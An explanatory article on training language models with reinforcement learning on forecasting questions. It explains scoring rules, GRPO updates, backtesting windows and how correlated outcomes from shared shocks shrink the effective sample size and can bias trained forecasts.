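# Why reinforcement learning on forecasting questions can overfit to a few common shocks

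## How is a language model trained on forecasting questions?

A forecasting question asks whether an event will happen by a given date, such as whether a central bank will cut its rate by July. Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train large language models on thousands of these questions. The model answers each question with a probability, and a formula compares that probability with the actual outcome to compute a number called the reward. An optimiser then changes the model's weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. The method has attracted interest largely because nobody has to grade the model's reasoning and the supply of questions seems endless.

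### One question from start to finish

In an invented example, somebody writes the question "Will the central bank of Arland cut its main interest rate before 1 July 2026?" on 2 March 2026. The resolution criteria, fixed in advance, require the bank itself to announce a rate below the current 4 per cent by 30 June, so a hint about future cuts does not count. The question also has an as-of date of 20 March, and the model must forecast from that date using only information available by then. It receives the question and summaries of a few news articles published by 20 March, which report that inflation has slowed, the governor has called a cut premature, and an election is due in May. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability of 0.70. On 11 June, the bank cuts its rate to 3.75 per cent. This outcome settles the question, which is called its resolution, and is used to calculate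 the model's reward.

Real training items look much like the made-up one about Arland. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes one on whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. It has an as-of date of 3 December 2025, criteria that exclude informal understandings, and ten summaries of news from the preceding two weeks.

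The outcome must not reach the model by any route before the model answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a forecast as admissible only if it depends solely on information available before the decision time. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) enforces this rule by separating two roles. The predictor, which is the model in training, receives only text dated up to the as-of date. The resolver, another language model with frozen weights, looks up the outcome in later news and never receives the forecast.

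Projects differ in how they give the model news. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes a research phase that runs once per question, before training, and produces a fixed prompt. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let the model search the web up to three times per question while it answers, with filters that remove material from after the as-of date.

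### Scoring a probability

The usual reward is based on the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better, so trainers use its negative, or one minus it, as the reward. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is ln p if the answer is Yes and ln(1 − p) if it is No. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The Arland forecast of 0.70 gets a Brier score of (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and a logarithmic score of ln 0.70 = −0.36. If the bank had held its rate, the same forecast would have got 0.49 and −1.20.

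| Stated probability | Brier, Yes | Brier, No | Logarithmic, Yes | Logarithmic, No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

A Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score falls without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. The Thinking Machines post reports steadier training with the Brier score and suggests that its bounded range is the reason. Groups that train on the logarithmic score usually clip the probabilities. Turtel and colleagues keep them between 0.001 and 0.999, so the score cannot fall below about −6.9.

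What recommends both scores is that they are strictly proper: the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and only then. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability of Yes and p the reported one. Then

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the true chance of a rate cut was 0.70, an honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Reporting 0.90 raises that to 0.25, and reporting 1.00 raises it to 0.30. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, lacks this property. Accuracy gives forecasts of 0.51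 and 0.99 the same score, whatever the outcome.

The choice of proper scoring rule matters in practice. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same data for the same number of steps, changing only which of five proper scoring rules they used. The resulting forecasters differed in how well their stated probabilities matched observed frequencies.

The proof that a scoring rule is proper concerns only the expected score, averaged over the ways the event could have gone. For a single question whose outcome is already fixed, the reported probability with the best score is always 0 or 1.

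### From the score to the weights

The standard training algorithm in this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. (The "policy" is the language model, taken as a probability distribution over the texts it might write.) One update goes as follows. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, so that the answers differ. Each sampled answer is a rollout. Turtel and colleagues used four per question in *Future-as-Label*, and eight is common elsewhere. The trainer scores every rollout and subtracts the group's mean reward. The remainder is the rollout's advantage, A. Finally the optimiser moves the weights in the direction

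(1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(rolloutᵢ),

where G is the number of rollouts and π(rolloutᵢ) is the probability that the model assigned to the text of rollout i. The gradient ∇ log π points towards weights under which that text is more likely. A positive advantage therefore makes the whole text more likely, the reasoning as well as the final number, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. The original algorithm, which Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, write out in full, also limits how far one update can go and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Several forecasting projects leave that division out.

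Suppose four rollouts on the Arland question end in forecasts of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, the true probability is 0.70, and the reward is one minus the Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward, Yes | Advantage, Yes | Reward, No | Advantage, No | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.145 | 0.19 | −0.355 | −0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | +0.065 | 0.51 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.005 | 0.64 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
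| 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.205 | 0.84 | +0.295 | −0.055 |

The bank cut its rate, so the optimiser uses the "Yes" columns. It reinforces the overconfident forecast of 0.90 more than twice as strongly as the correct forecast of 0.70. If the bank had held its rate, the optimiser would have reinforced 0.40 most. The correct forecast has the highest value only in the last column, which weights the two outcomes by their true probabilities. No single training question provides that column, so training has to approximate it by averaging over many questions.

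Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that, for a model working from fixed evidence, subtracting the group mean keeps the direction of the expected update and only multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G. Their proof assumes that rollouts are drawn independently and scored against the same outcome. Extra rollouts therefore average out the randomness in what the model writes, but not the randomness in how the event turned out. Afifi and colleagues ran 33 updates of 64 questions with 8 rollouts each, which gave 16,896 scored forecasts but only about 2,100 resolutions. Forecasting the same event from several dates also adds forecasts without adding outcomes. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks this way, and every task for a given event shares its outcome.

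### Why the questions come from the past

Training a forecaster on questions about the future would be slow, because no reward could be given until the question resolved. The Arland question would take over two months to yield one reward. GRPO needs fresh rollouts from the updated model at each step, so the waits add up. Even if every question resolved in a week, 33 successive updates would take 231 days.

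*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that live training is possible for questions with very short horizons. Every evening, the system collects questions that should resolve the next day and stores the model's rollouts, then fills in the rewards about 24 hours later. For longer horizons, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider waiting impractical, so in *Forecast-Dojo* they replay events that have already resolved. They show the model dated news and withhold the outcome until it has committed to a forecast.

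In a backtest, forecasters evaluate a model by having it forecast, as of a past date, events whose outcomes they already know. Training on past events does the same and then updates the model's weights. This is much faster than waiting for events to happen, because the model can be rewarded as soon as it answers. However, the questions must resolve between the model's knowledge cutoff, which is the date when its developer says its training data end, and today. The model may remember the outcomes of earlier events, and later events have no outcomes to score against yet. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a cutoff of 30 November 2023 that is asked on 12 December 2023 whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and bring it back from orbit by June 2024. The question resolved Yes on 14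 March 2024. Some groups use only events from after the model's release, because a stated cutoff can be wrong.

This window is narrow. The training forecasts in Ye and colleagues' *AlphaBet* span seven months, from August 2025 to February 2026, and the questions in the Thinking Machines post run from August 2024 to December 2025. Paleka and colleagues found in 2025 that the window was shrinking because developers were training on more recent data and replacing their models faster. Using an older model would widen it, but Lee and colleagues note that older models forecast worse and lack recent background. A trainer's questions therefore all come from a short period, however many there are.

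### Where the questions come from

Prediction markets are the most convenient source of questions. On Polymarket, for example, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Each contract has written criteria, a date and eventually an outcome, and its price can be read as the crowd's probability. Afifi and colleagues took their 2,113 training questions from Polymarket, keeping only those with at least $5,000 of trading and a price between 0.10 and 0.90 on the as-of date, to exclude questions whose outcome the crowd already considered nearly certain. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus offer fewer questions, but they are carefully written. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 2,000 such questions, alongside about 50,000 from a set called OpenForesight.

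Large sets of forecasting questions are usually generated from news. A language model reads articles published up to the as-of date and writes questions about what might happen next, and a resolver finds the answers in later articles. Turtel and colleagues used this method to add 100,000 questions to 10,000 from Polymarket. The method is cheap, and one news story can lead to many questions.

Each source of questions has its own bias. Paleka and colleagues observe that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sport. They also observe that news covers what happened far more often than what did not, so questions written with hindsight tend to resolve Yes. Writing questions from articles published before the outcome seems to avoid this Yes bias. In the news-based set that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, only 27 per cent of the training questions resolved Yes.

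### How the reward differs from mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning of this kind became known for its results in mathematics and programming, where Turtel and colleagues describe outcomes as deterministic and instantly verifiable. A correct proof step stays correct, and a program that passes its tests today will pass them tomorrow, so a model is rewarded whenever its answer is right.

The best possible forecast can score worse than a poorly reasoned one. If an event has a true probability of 0.70, the best forecast is 0.70, but it scores worse than a careless 0.40 the three times in ten that the event doesn't happen, and worse than an unreasoned 0.99 when it does. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes the reward too easy to obtain. A model can raise its score on the training questions by pushing its answers towards 0 or 1, whether or not its evidence supports such confidence,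 whereas a correct answer in mathematics is hard to reach without sound intermediate steps. They also point out that memorising does a different kind of damage in forecasting. A memorised answer to an equation is still right when the equation comes up again, but remembering the result of a coin toss doesn't help predict the next one, for which the right forecast is still 0.50.

Good forecasts often score worse than bad ones on individual questions, but by the law of large numbers they score better on average over enough questions. This holds only if the outcomes do not depend too heavily on the same events and the model is forecasting rather than recalling outcomes. A common shock is an event between the as-of date and resolution that moves the outcomes of many questions together. In Arland, for example, the May election may decide the interest rate, the exchange rate, the budget and whether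 half the cabinet keep their posts. A thousand questions that depend on the election may therefore contain few independent outcomes. The model may also already know the outcomes. If its training data include a report of the June rate cut, it can give the cut a probability of 0.99 "as of 20 March" and get almost the full reward without forecasting.

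## Why can thousands of questions carry the information of a few events?

If a forecaster expects Arland's government to win the May election and it loses, forecasts on many questions will be wrong for the same reason, and the thousandth mistake adds little information to the first few. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview whole villages instead of scattered individuals, and their formula for it applies to forecasting questions almost unchanged.

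### From correlated errors to an effective sample size

An event cluster is a group of questions whose outcomes depend on the same underlying event. The forecast error on a question is y − p, the outcome minus the stated probability, so the Arland forecast of 0.70 had an error of +0.30 when the bank cut its rate. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two forecast errors from the same event cluster. If ρ is 0, the questions in a cluster carry as much information as the same number of unrelated questions, while if ρ is 1, they carry only as much as a single question.

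Take n questions in equal clusters of m. Suppose that every error has variance σ², that two errors from the same cluster have covariance ρσ², and that errors from different clusters are uncorrelated. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, and each question has m − 1 partners in its cluster, so

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

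Independent questions would give σ²/n. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 book on survey sampling by Kish. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If 10,000 questions cover 50 events, with 200 questions per event and a within-event correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7. The 10,000 questions then carry about as much information as 165 independent ones. Writing more questions about the same events hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of events divided by ρ, here 50 / 0.3 ≈ 167. Adding 50 new events with 200 questions each would double the effective sample size to about 330.

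| Questions per event (50 events) | Total questions | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 345 | 135 | 55 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 725 | 159 | 55 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 913 | 165 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 981 | 166 | 56 |
| Ceiling | – | 1,000 | 167 | 56 |

At ρ = 0.3, the first 500 questions are worth 135 independent ones, and the next 49,500 add only 31.

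Real clusters differ in size, and the large ones have the most influence. If every question counts equally, the formula still holds with m replaced by the size-weighted mean Σmⱼ²/n, where mⱼ is the size of cluster j. Suppose one election accounts for 2,000 of the 10,000 questions and the other 49 events share the rest equally. The weighted mean rises from 200 to 531, and the effective sample size falls from 165 to about 63.

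### A hidden coin

Correlations much smaller than 0.3 are also harmful. Paleka and colleagues describe a toy model in which a hidden toss of a fair coin picks one of two possible worlds. If the coin lands heads, every question has a 2/3 chance of resolving Yes, and if it lands tails, every question has a 1/3 chance. Given the result of the toss, the questions are independent of one another. A forecaster who cannot see the coin should answer 1/2 every time, which is the average of the two chances. Paleka and colleagues use the model to show that a forecaster who gambles on the coin can beat an honest one in a contest, but it also gives an exact value for the correlation ρ.

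Each outcome is 1 with probability 1/2, so its variance is 1/4. Two questions both resolve Yes with probability

½ · (2/3)² + ½ · (1/3)² = 5/18.

For independent questions the probability would be 1/4. The difference, 5/18 − 1/4 = 1/36, is the covariance, so ρ = (1/36) / (1/4) = 1/9. (The forecast is always 1/2, so the errors have the same correlation as the outcomes.) All n questions share one toss and form a single cluster, which makes them worth

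n / [1 + (n − 1)/9] = 9n / (n + 8).

Ten questions from one toss carry as much information as 5 independent questions, a hundred as much as 8.3, and a thousand as much as 8.9. Adding more questions from the same toss never raises this above 9.

The limit arises because close to 667 or close to 333 of a thousand questions resolve Yes, and practically never 500. The share of Yes answers therefore differs from 1/2 by about 1/6, which is also the standard deviation of the share of heads in nine tosses of a fair coin. The thousand results almost certainly reveal which of the two worlds occurred, but they don't help predict which world the next toss will produce. Even so, if about 667 questions resolved Yes, moving every forecast towards 2/3 would raise the training reward.

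The same calculation works for other shocks. If a hidden event moves the chance of Yes to q + d or q − d with equal probability, then ρ = d² / [q(1 − q)]. Suppose a rate cut in Arland has a 0.90 chance if the opposition wins the election and a 0.50 chance if the government wins, and each is equally likely to win. The overall chance of a cut is 0.70, so ρ = 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19. Any number of questions like this one then carries at most as much information as about five independent questions. For a weaker shock that moves probabilities by only 0.05 either side of one half, ρ = 0.01 and the limit is 100 independent questions.

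An effective sample size is specific to the quantity being averaged. The limit of nine applies to the average error. A forecaster who always answers 1/2 gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question in both worlds, so the average score does not vary, and a trainer who looked only at the spread of the scores would not notice the problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a related warning about safety tests. The design effect is an approximation for variances, so using the effective sample size in another formula as if it were a real count of trials gives only a rough guide.

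### Which correlation matters

Many questions can resolve the same way without causing harm if the forecaster expects it. One *ForecastBench* (2024) question template listed by Paleka and colleagues asks whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date than on the forecast date. *ForecastBench* is a benchmark that regularly releases new questions. Nearly every station cools between October and December, so nearly every such question resolves No. A forecaster who accounts for the season gives each question a low probability, and the resulting errors are small. But the forecaster cannot know in October whether a warm spell will cover the whole country on the December date.

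How much information the questions carry therefore depends on the correlation between forecast errors, given the information available at the as-of date. In the coin model, a forecaster who can see the coin predicts 2/3 after one result and 1/3 after the other. The outcomes are still correlated across tosses, but the errors are independent, so a thousand questions carry as much information as a thousand independent ones.

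A shock mainly affects forecasts made before it happens on questions that resolve afterwards. A forecast made on 20 March about Arland's interest rate at the end of June is exposed to the May election. A forecast made on 1 June is not, because the forecaster already knows who won. A 20 March forecast about the end of April is also mostly unaffected, because the question resolves before the vote. Paleka and colleagues conclude that different resolution dates alone are not enough to separate two sets of questions. For example, sets that resolve in different months of 2025 still share the American presidential election of November 2024 if the forecaster answers both as of September 2024.

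Even a perfect forecaster has correlated errors. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, studies human experts who answer test questions so that analysts can decide how much weight to give their judgement. In Calleo's model, an ideal expert states exactly the right probability distribution for each quantity, but the errors are still correlated because the quantities share influences that the expert has not observed. Experts who have observed more of these influences have less correlated errors. In one simulation with 20 questions, the average estimated design effect was 1.98 for well-calibrated generalists and 1.45 for well-calibrated experts with extra information.

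ρ therefore depends on the forecaster and the evidence in the prompt as well as on the question set. If the as-of date is 1 June but the news summaries never mention Arland's new government, the election is still a common shock for a model whose training data end in March.

### When questions do not fall into neat clusters

Some questions are mutually exclusive. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal asking whether he will become Pope. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the correlation between any two outcomes is −1/99, and the design effect is 1 − 99/99 = 0. Taken literally, this makes the 100 questions equivalent to infinitely many independent ones. The rules of the conclave guarantee that exactly one question resolves Yes, so the average error is zero whoever wins and doesn't measure forecasting ability.

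The sensible remedy is to count the conclave as one event with 100 options. Ye and colleagues do this in *Forecast-Dojo* with bundles of mutually exclusive Polymarket contracts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, also separates an event from the yes-or-no markets under it. In some of its events, more than one market can resolve Yes, such as when each market covers a different person a president might meet.

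Correlations with opposite signs can also hide dependence. Suppose an opposition victory makes half of the Arland questions more likely to resolve Yes and the other half less likely, by the same amount. The positive and negative correlations nearly cancel, and the design effect comes out at 1 − ρ, as though the clustered questions carried more information than independent ones. But they all still depend on one election, and a language model can learn from their wording which way the result pushed each of them. Before calculating ρ, a trainer should reword the questions so that the result pushes them all toward the same answer, for example by changing "Will the finance minister stay?" to "Will the finance minister leave?"

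Clusters also overlap. Arland's exchange rate may depend on the election and on the price of oil, and the oil price links it to questions about a dozen other countries. The general formula needs no clusters, only the average correlation r over all pairs of questions:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

In the example with 50 events, r averages only 0.006 because most pairs of questions concern different events. Even so, the 10,000 questions carry only as much information as 165 independent ones.

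Paleka and colleagues observe that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic probably affects nearly every question of real-world relevance. If such shocks create a correlation of just 0.01 between questions about different events, the 10,000 questions carry as much information as about 63 independent questions, instead of 165. The effective sample size can also no longer exceed 1 / 0.01 = 100, however many new events the trainer adds. Calleo derives a similar limit for experts who state three quantiles per question. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

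### Why one period cannot reveal ρ

Applying these formulas requires a value for ρ, which is hard to estimate from the narrow window of usable questions. Suppose a forecaster in the coin model assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of a thousand questions, and 667 resolve Yes. The coin may have landed heads, or the forecaster's probabilities may always be too low, and both explanations fit the data equally well. Calleo makes the general point that with only one set of outcomes, nobody can fully separate a surprise shared by all the questions from a bias in the forecaster. Calculating the correlation around the observed average doesn't help, because within a single toss the outcomes vary independently around 2/3, so the estimate comes out near zero.

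With 50 separate events, a trainer can compare them and estimate how strongly the questions within each event are correlated, but can't detect correlation shared by all the questions in the period. This problem is worst for rare shocks. Suppose a pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting during the period and would raise the probability of Yes from 0.50 to 0.90 on every question. Then the correlation between questions, ρ, is about 0.0125, and any number of questions carries at most as much information as about 80 independent ones. Yet in 49 periods out of 50, no pandemic starts and the questions look independent.

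Calleo estimated the dependence in three real panels, whose experts answered 21 questions on political violence, 18 on terrorism and conflict, and 20 on oil and economic growth. Many of the questions asked for the same quantity in different regions or periods. In the main estimates, the three sets carried about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent questions, respectively. These figures are rough. The estimate for political violence ranged from 8 to 15 under other assumptions about how quickly the dependence fades as questions become less similar. In all three panels, the estimated reach of the dependence hit the upper limit Calleo had set, so that limit partly determined the estimates.

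### How data sets gain rows without gaining events

The simplest way to enlarge a data set is to ask about the same event on several dates. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.50 in March and, after more news, either 0.70 or 0.30 in April. The March error has a variance of 0.25 and the April error a variance of 0.21. Because the forecaster is calibrated, the news between the two dates is uncorrelated with the April error, so the covariance of the two errors is also 0.21. Their correlation is √(0.21 / 0.25) = 0.92, so the second forecast adds very little information. If the correlation ρ between errors on the same event is 0.9, the 3,965 tasks that *AlphaBet* made from 1,028 events carry about as much information as 1,110 independent tasks, even if no shock links one event to another.

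Repeated forecasts do not always distort a result. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) treats every forecast on Metaculus as a separate observation, even though one person may update their forecast on an event many times. As a check, it repeats the analysis with only each person's first or last forecast on each event, and the results change little. This check is limited because different people's forecasts on one event still share its outcome.

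Giving one question several resolution dates has much the same effect as asking it on several forecast dates. In ForecastBench, a question built from a statistical series resolves on several dates, and Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) note in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that the same question can also return in later releases. For training, they kept one release and one resolution date per question. In their test set, they removed the repeats across releases but kept all the resolution dates, so some of its 1,587 questions differ only in when they resolve.

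Rewording questions adds rows even faster. Yuan and colleagues expanded 1,587 test questions to 11,472 by having a language model write related versions of each: its opposite, its mutually exclusive alternatives, and stricter or looser versions, such as a candidate winning by at least 5 per cent instead of at least 1 per cent. They used the new questions to make forecasts logically consistent and left them out of their main accuracy score. Training with rewards based on the outcomes of all 11,472 questions would use seven times as many rows to cover the same events. Prediction markets also contain related questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark built on Polymarket questions, notes that its formula for standard errors assumes independent markets and that several markets on the same election would violate this assumption.

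Questions generated from the same template can also be correlated, though this is less obvious because they can concern different things. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the effective sample is 29 per cent of the number of prompts. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules that engineers had written, about 44 per rule. They report a measured intraclass correlation of 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130 questions.

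Other results from De Silva and colleagues suggest that this overstates the dependence between questions. Their confidence intervals were 3.2 times as wide when they used the rule as the unit as when they treated every question as independent. Variance grows with the square of the width, so the design effect was about 10 rather than 40. That would make the questions worth about 500 independent ones and put ρ at about 0.2. The templates still reduce the effective sample size by nine-tenths, but the estimate of that size varies fourfold with the method, even in a dataset where the rule behind each question is known.

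### Do half of ForecastBench's questions move together?

Paleka and colleagues reproduce a table of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, 3,220 of which come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. They present it as evidence that the benchmark leans heavily towards a few topics. Questions from the same database can be about different events, so the ACLED half of the benchmark is not necessarily one cluster.

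All 3,220 questions follow two templates. One asks whether a country will have more events of a given type, such as riots or battles, over 30 days than its monthly average for the past year. The other asks, in effect, whether the number will rise more than tenfold. There is no obvious shock that affects both protests in Peru and battles in Sudan in the same month.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes 40 of these questions from October 2025, 20 from each template, covering 30 countries and six types of event. None of the tenfold rises happened, but such rises are so rare that this isn't evidence of correlation. A forecaster who gives each one a probability of 0.01 is off by only 0.01 each time, so these questions add very little information, whether or not they are correlated. Of the 20 questions about any increase, five resolved Yes. A worldwide surge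 in violence would have produced many more, so there probably wasn't one that autumn, but data from a single autumn can't rule out surges at other times.

The clearest dependence in that set is within each question. Each of the 40 questions resolves on three dates, and all three resolutions compare the new count with the same past average. Anyone with access to the database can look up that average before forecasting, but the forecasting system in the study had only web search. If it misjudged how violent the past year had been in some country, it could repeat the mistake on all three dates.

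Outcomes in neighbouring countries are probably correlated too. In all three of Calleo's panels, questions about the same region had correlated errors, although most of those questions concerned whole regions over years or decades, not single countries over a month. Suppose the ACLED questions form one cluster per country, each with 12 questions (six event types in two templates). With ρ = 0.1 within each cluster and no correlation between countries, the 3,220 questions carry as much information as about 1,500 independent ones. If questions about different countries also have a correlation of 0.01, that number falls to about 94. The published table doesn't contain enough information to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

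The table's 509 questions from Yahoo Finance are more likely to form a single cluster. Each asks whether a share price will close higher on a later date than on the forecast date, so a market-wide fall between those dates would make most of them resolve to No.

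## How does training turn one shared shock into a lasting bias?

Suppose a model trains on questions about share prices from a month when the whole market fell. It earns more reward by giving a low probability to any price rise, whichever company the question names. If the market recovers the next month and the model still gives low probabilities to rises, its forecasts will be worse than before training.

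No published experiment appears to isolate this effect in a trained forecaster. The mathematics shows that the reward pushes a model toward this bias, but claims about how far a real model moves rest mostly on argument, with a few measurements of related effects.

### What a proper score rewards after a shock

A proper score favours the true probability only in expectation, and training replaces that expectation with an average over the outcomes that actually occurred. If a model gives the same probability p to a set of similar questions, and a share f of them resolve Yes, the average Brier score is

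f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The best forecast is therefore f, the observed share of Yes outcomes. As the set grows, f approaches the true probability if the questions are independent, but if they share a shock, it approaches the probability of Yes given how the shock turned out. Suppose a thousand questions depend on Arland's election in the same way as the rate cut, with a 0.90 chance of Yes if the opposition wins and 0.50 if it loses, and the opposition wins. About 900 questions then resolve Yes, and a forecast of 0.90 earns the highest reward, even though the right forecast on the evidence available in March was 0.70.

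Existing guarantees do not rule out a lasting bias from one shared shock. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues prove that a model with the highest expected score finds all the relevant evidence and reports the probability that this evidence supports. The expected score averages over every way events could have gone, but a trainer has only the outcomes that occurred. Ye and colleagues note that running a resolved question again does not draw a new outcome.

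The same gap appears in Lee and colleagues' argument about what to train on. In their example, a SpaceX launch depends on an earlier test, which goes well with probability π. The launch succeeds with probability β if the test goes well and α if it goes badly, so before the test, the "hidden probability" of a successful launch is (1 − π)α + πβ. Lee and colleagues argue that market prices are the better training target when few similar events exist, and that actual outcomes are better when there are many, because their average converges on the hidden probability. But their simulation draws a fresh test for every launch. If all the launches depended on one test, the average outcome would converge on α or β instead, and adding launches would only bring it closer to that value.

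Economists face the same problem when they estimate how much households dislike risk. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco, 2015) describes households that divide their income between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset's return depends on a shock common to everyone and on luck particular to each household. An economist who observes a single period can measure how much individual luck varies, but cannot measure how much the common shock could have varied. The risky asset therefore looks safer than it was, and the households' caution looks like an extreme dislike of risk. Observing more households in the same period does not correct the estimate. In simulations of a richer model, ignoring common shocks made the estimated risk aversion five to six times too high.

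### Why larger batches do not help

The optimiser averages gradients over a batch of questions, which ought to cancel out bad luck. For a reward of −(p − y)², the derivative with respect to the forecast is 2(y − p), or twice the forecast error. When several questions pull on the same forecast, their gradients therefore have the same correlation ρ as their errors. If one question's gradient has variance σ², and all n questions in the batch share a shock, the average gradient has variance

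σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

This is the formula for clustered questions with the whole batch as one cluster. The second term shrinks as the batch size n grows, but the first does not depend on n. In the coin model, where one hidden toss gives every question the same chance of Yes, either 2/3 or 1/3, ρ is 1/9. At a forecast of 1/2, σ² is 1.

| Questions in the batch | Variance, independent questions | Variance, one shared coin |
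|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 512 | 0.002 | 0.113 |
| 4,096 | 0.0002 | 0.111 |

More rollouts do not help either. Sampling R answers per question adds a third term, τ²/(nR), where τ² is the variance due to randomness in what the model writes, and increasing R shrinks only that term. Mixing unrelated events does help. If a batch contains equal numbers of questions from K events, the first term falls to ρσ²/K. But if one shock affects every question in the period, K stays at 1, however varied the questions look.

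This variance measures how much the average gradient would differ if history were rerun with a new coin toss. Within one history, the deviation is the same in every batch, so it doesn't cancel out over a long run. After heads, two thirds of the questions resolve Yes, so at a forecast of 1/2 the average gradient is 2(2/3 − 1/2) = +1/3. Its square, 1/9, is the variance that no batch size removes. Later batches keep pushing the forecast up toward 2/3. If each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.61 after 10 updates and to 0.66 after 33.

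### What the wrong lesson costs

The trained model now answers 2/3 to every question. That is the right answer if the coin lands heads again, but it may just as well land tails.

| Forecast | Brier score after heads | Brier score after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (honest) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 (learned after heads) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |

The logarithmic score gives the same ranking. Paleka and colleagues calculate that a forecast of 2/3 has an expected score of −0.64 per question after heads and −0.87 after tails, an average of about −0.75. The honest forecast gets −0.69 either way.

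When a shock is equally likely to move the probability up or down by d, an honest forecast is off by d in both worlds, which adds a penalty of d² to its expected Brier score. The trained forecast is exactly right in one world but off by 2d in the other, so its penalty is either 0 or 4d², which averages 2d². Training therefore improves the score by d² on the period it used and worsens it by d² on average in new periods. For the Arland questions, where d is 0.20, both changes are 0.04. A shock that moves probabilities by only 0.05 changes the score by 0.0025, so most of the damage comes from large shocks.

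The loss doesn't show up in the training scores. It wouldn't show up on a test set made from a random tenth of the questions either, because those questions depend on the same coin flip, and the trained model would score 0.222 on them too.

A language model is more flexible than a single number, so it need not shift every forecast. It can learn that Arland's questions went one way and Brazil's another. Since the prompt usually contains the date, it could also learn that rates fell in the spring of 2026 without changing its forecasts for other years. But when every training prompt comes from the same few months, it would earn the same reward by learning that rate cuts are likelier than they seem in general. Nobody seems to have shown empirically which of these lessons a real model learns.

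### Facts, tilts and skills

Very different changes in the model can raise its reward on the Arland questions. It may have learned that the opposition won, which improves its forecasts on every question that depends on the election. In later periods, this fact is background knowledge that helps with questions about the new government but doesn't show forecasting ability.

The model may instead have learned a bias, such as giving more weight to political and economic change in general. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on many economic indicators during a boom and may then forecast badly in a downturn. Such a bias improves forecasts of unrelated events from the same period, so it is easier to mistake for skill than a memorised fact is. It makes forecasts worse only when conditions change.

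Or the model may have learned a skill that works in any period, such as checking how many times the central bank will meet before the deadline. The trainer wants the model to learn this skill, but the reward is the same in all three cases.

A bias can be hard to distinguish from a forecasting skill, even in principle. A model might learn from its training questions that governments lose elections after a year of high inflation. That could be a lasting pattern or an accident of the elections held that year, and adding more questions about the same elections would not show which.

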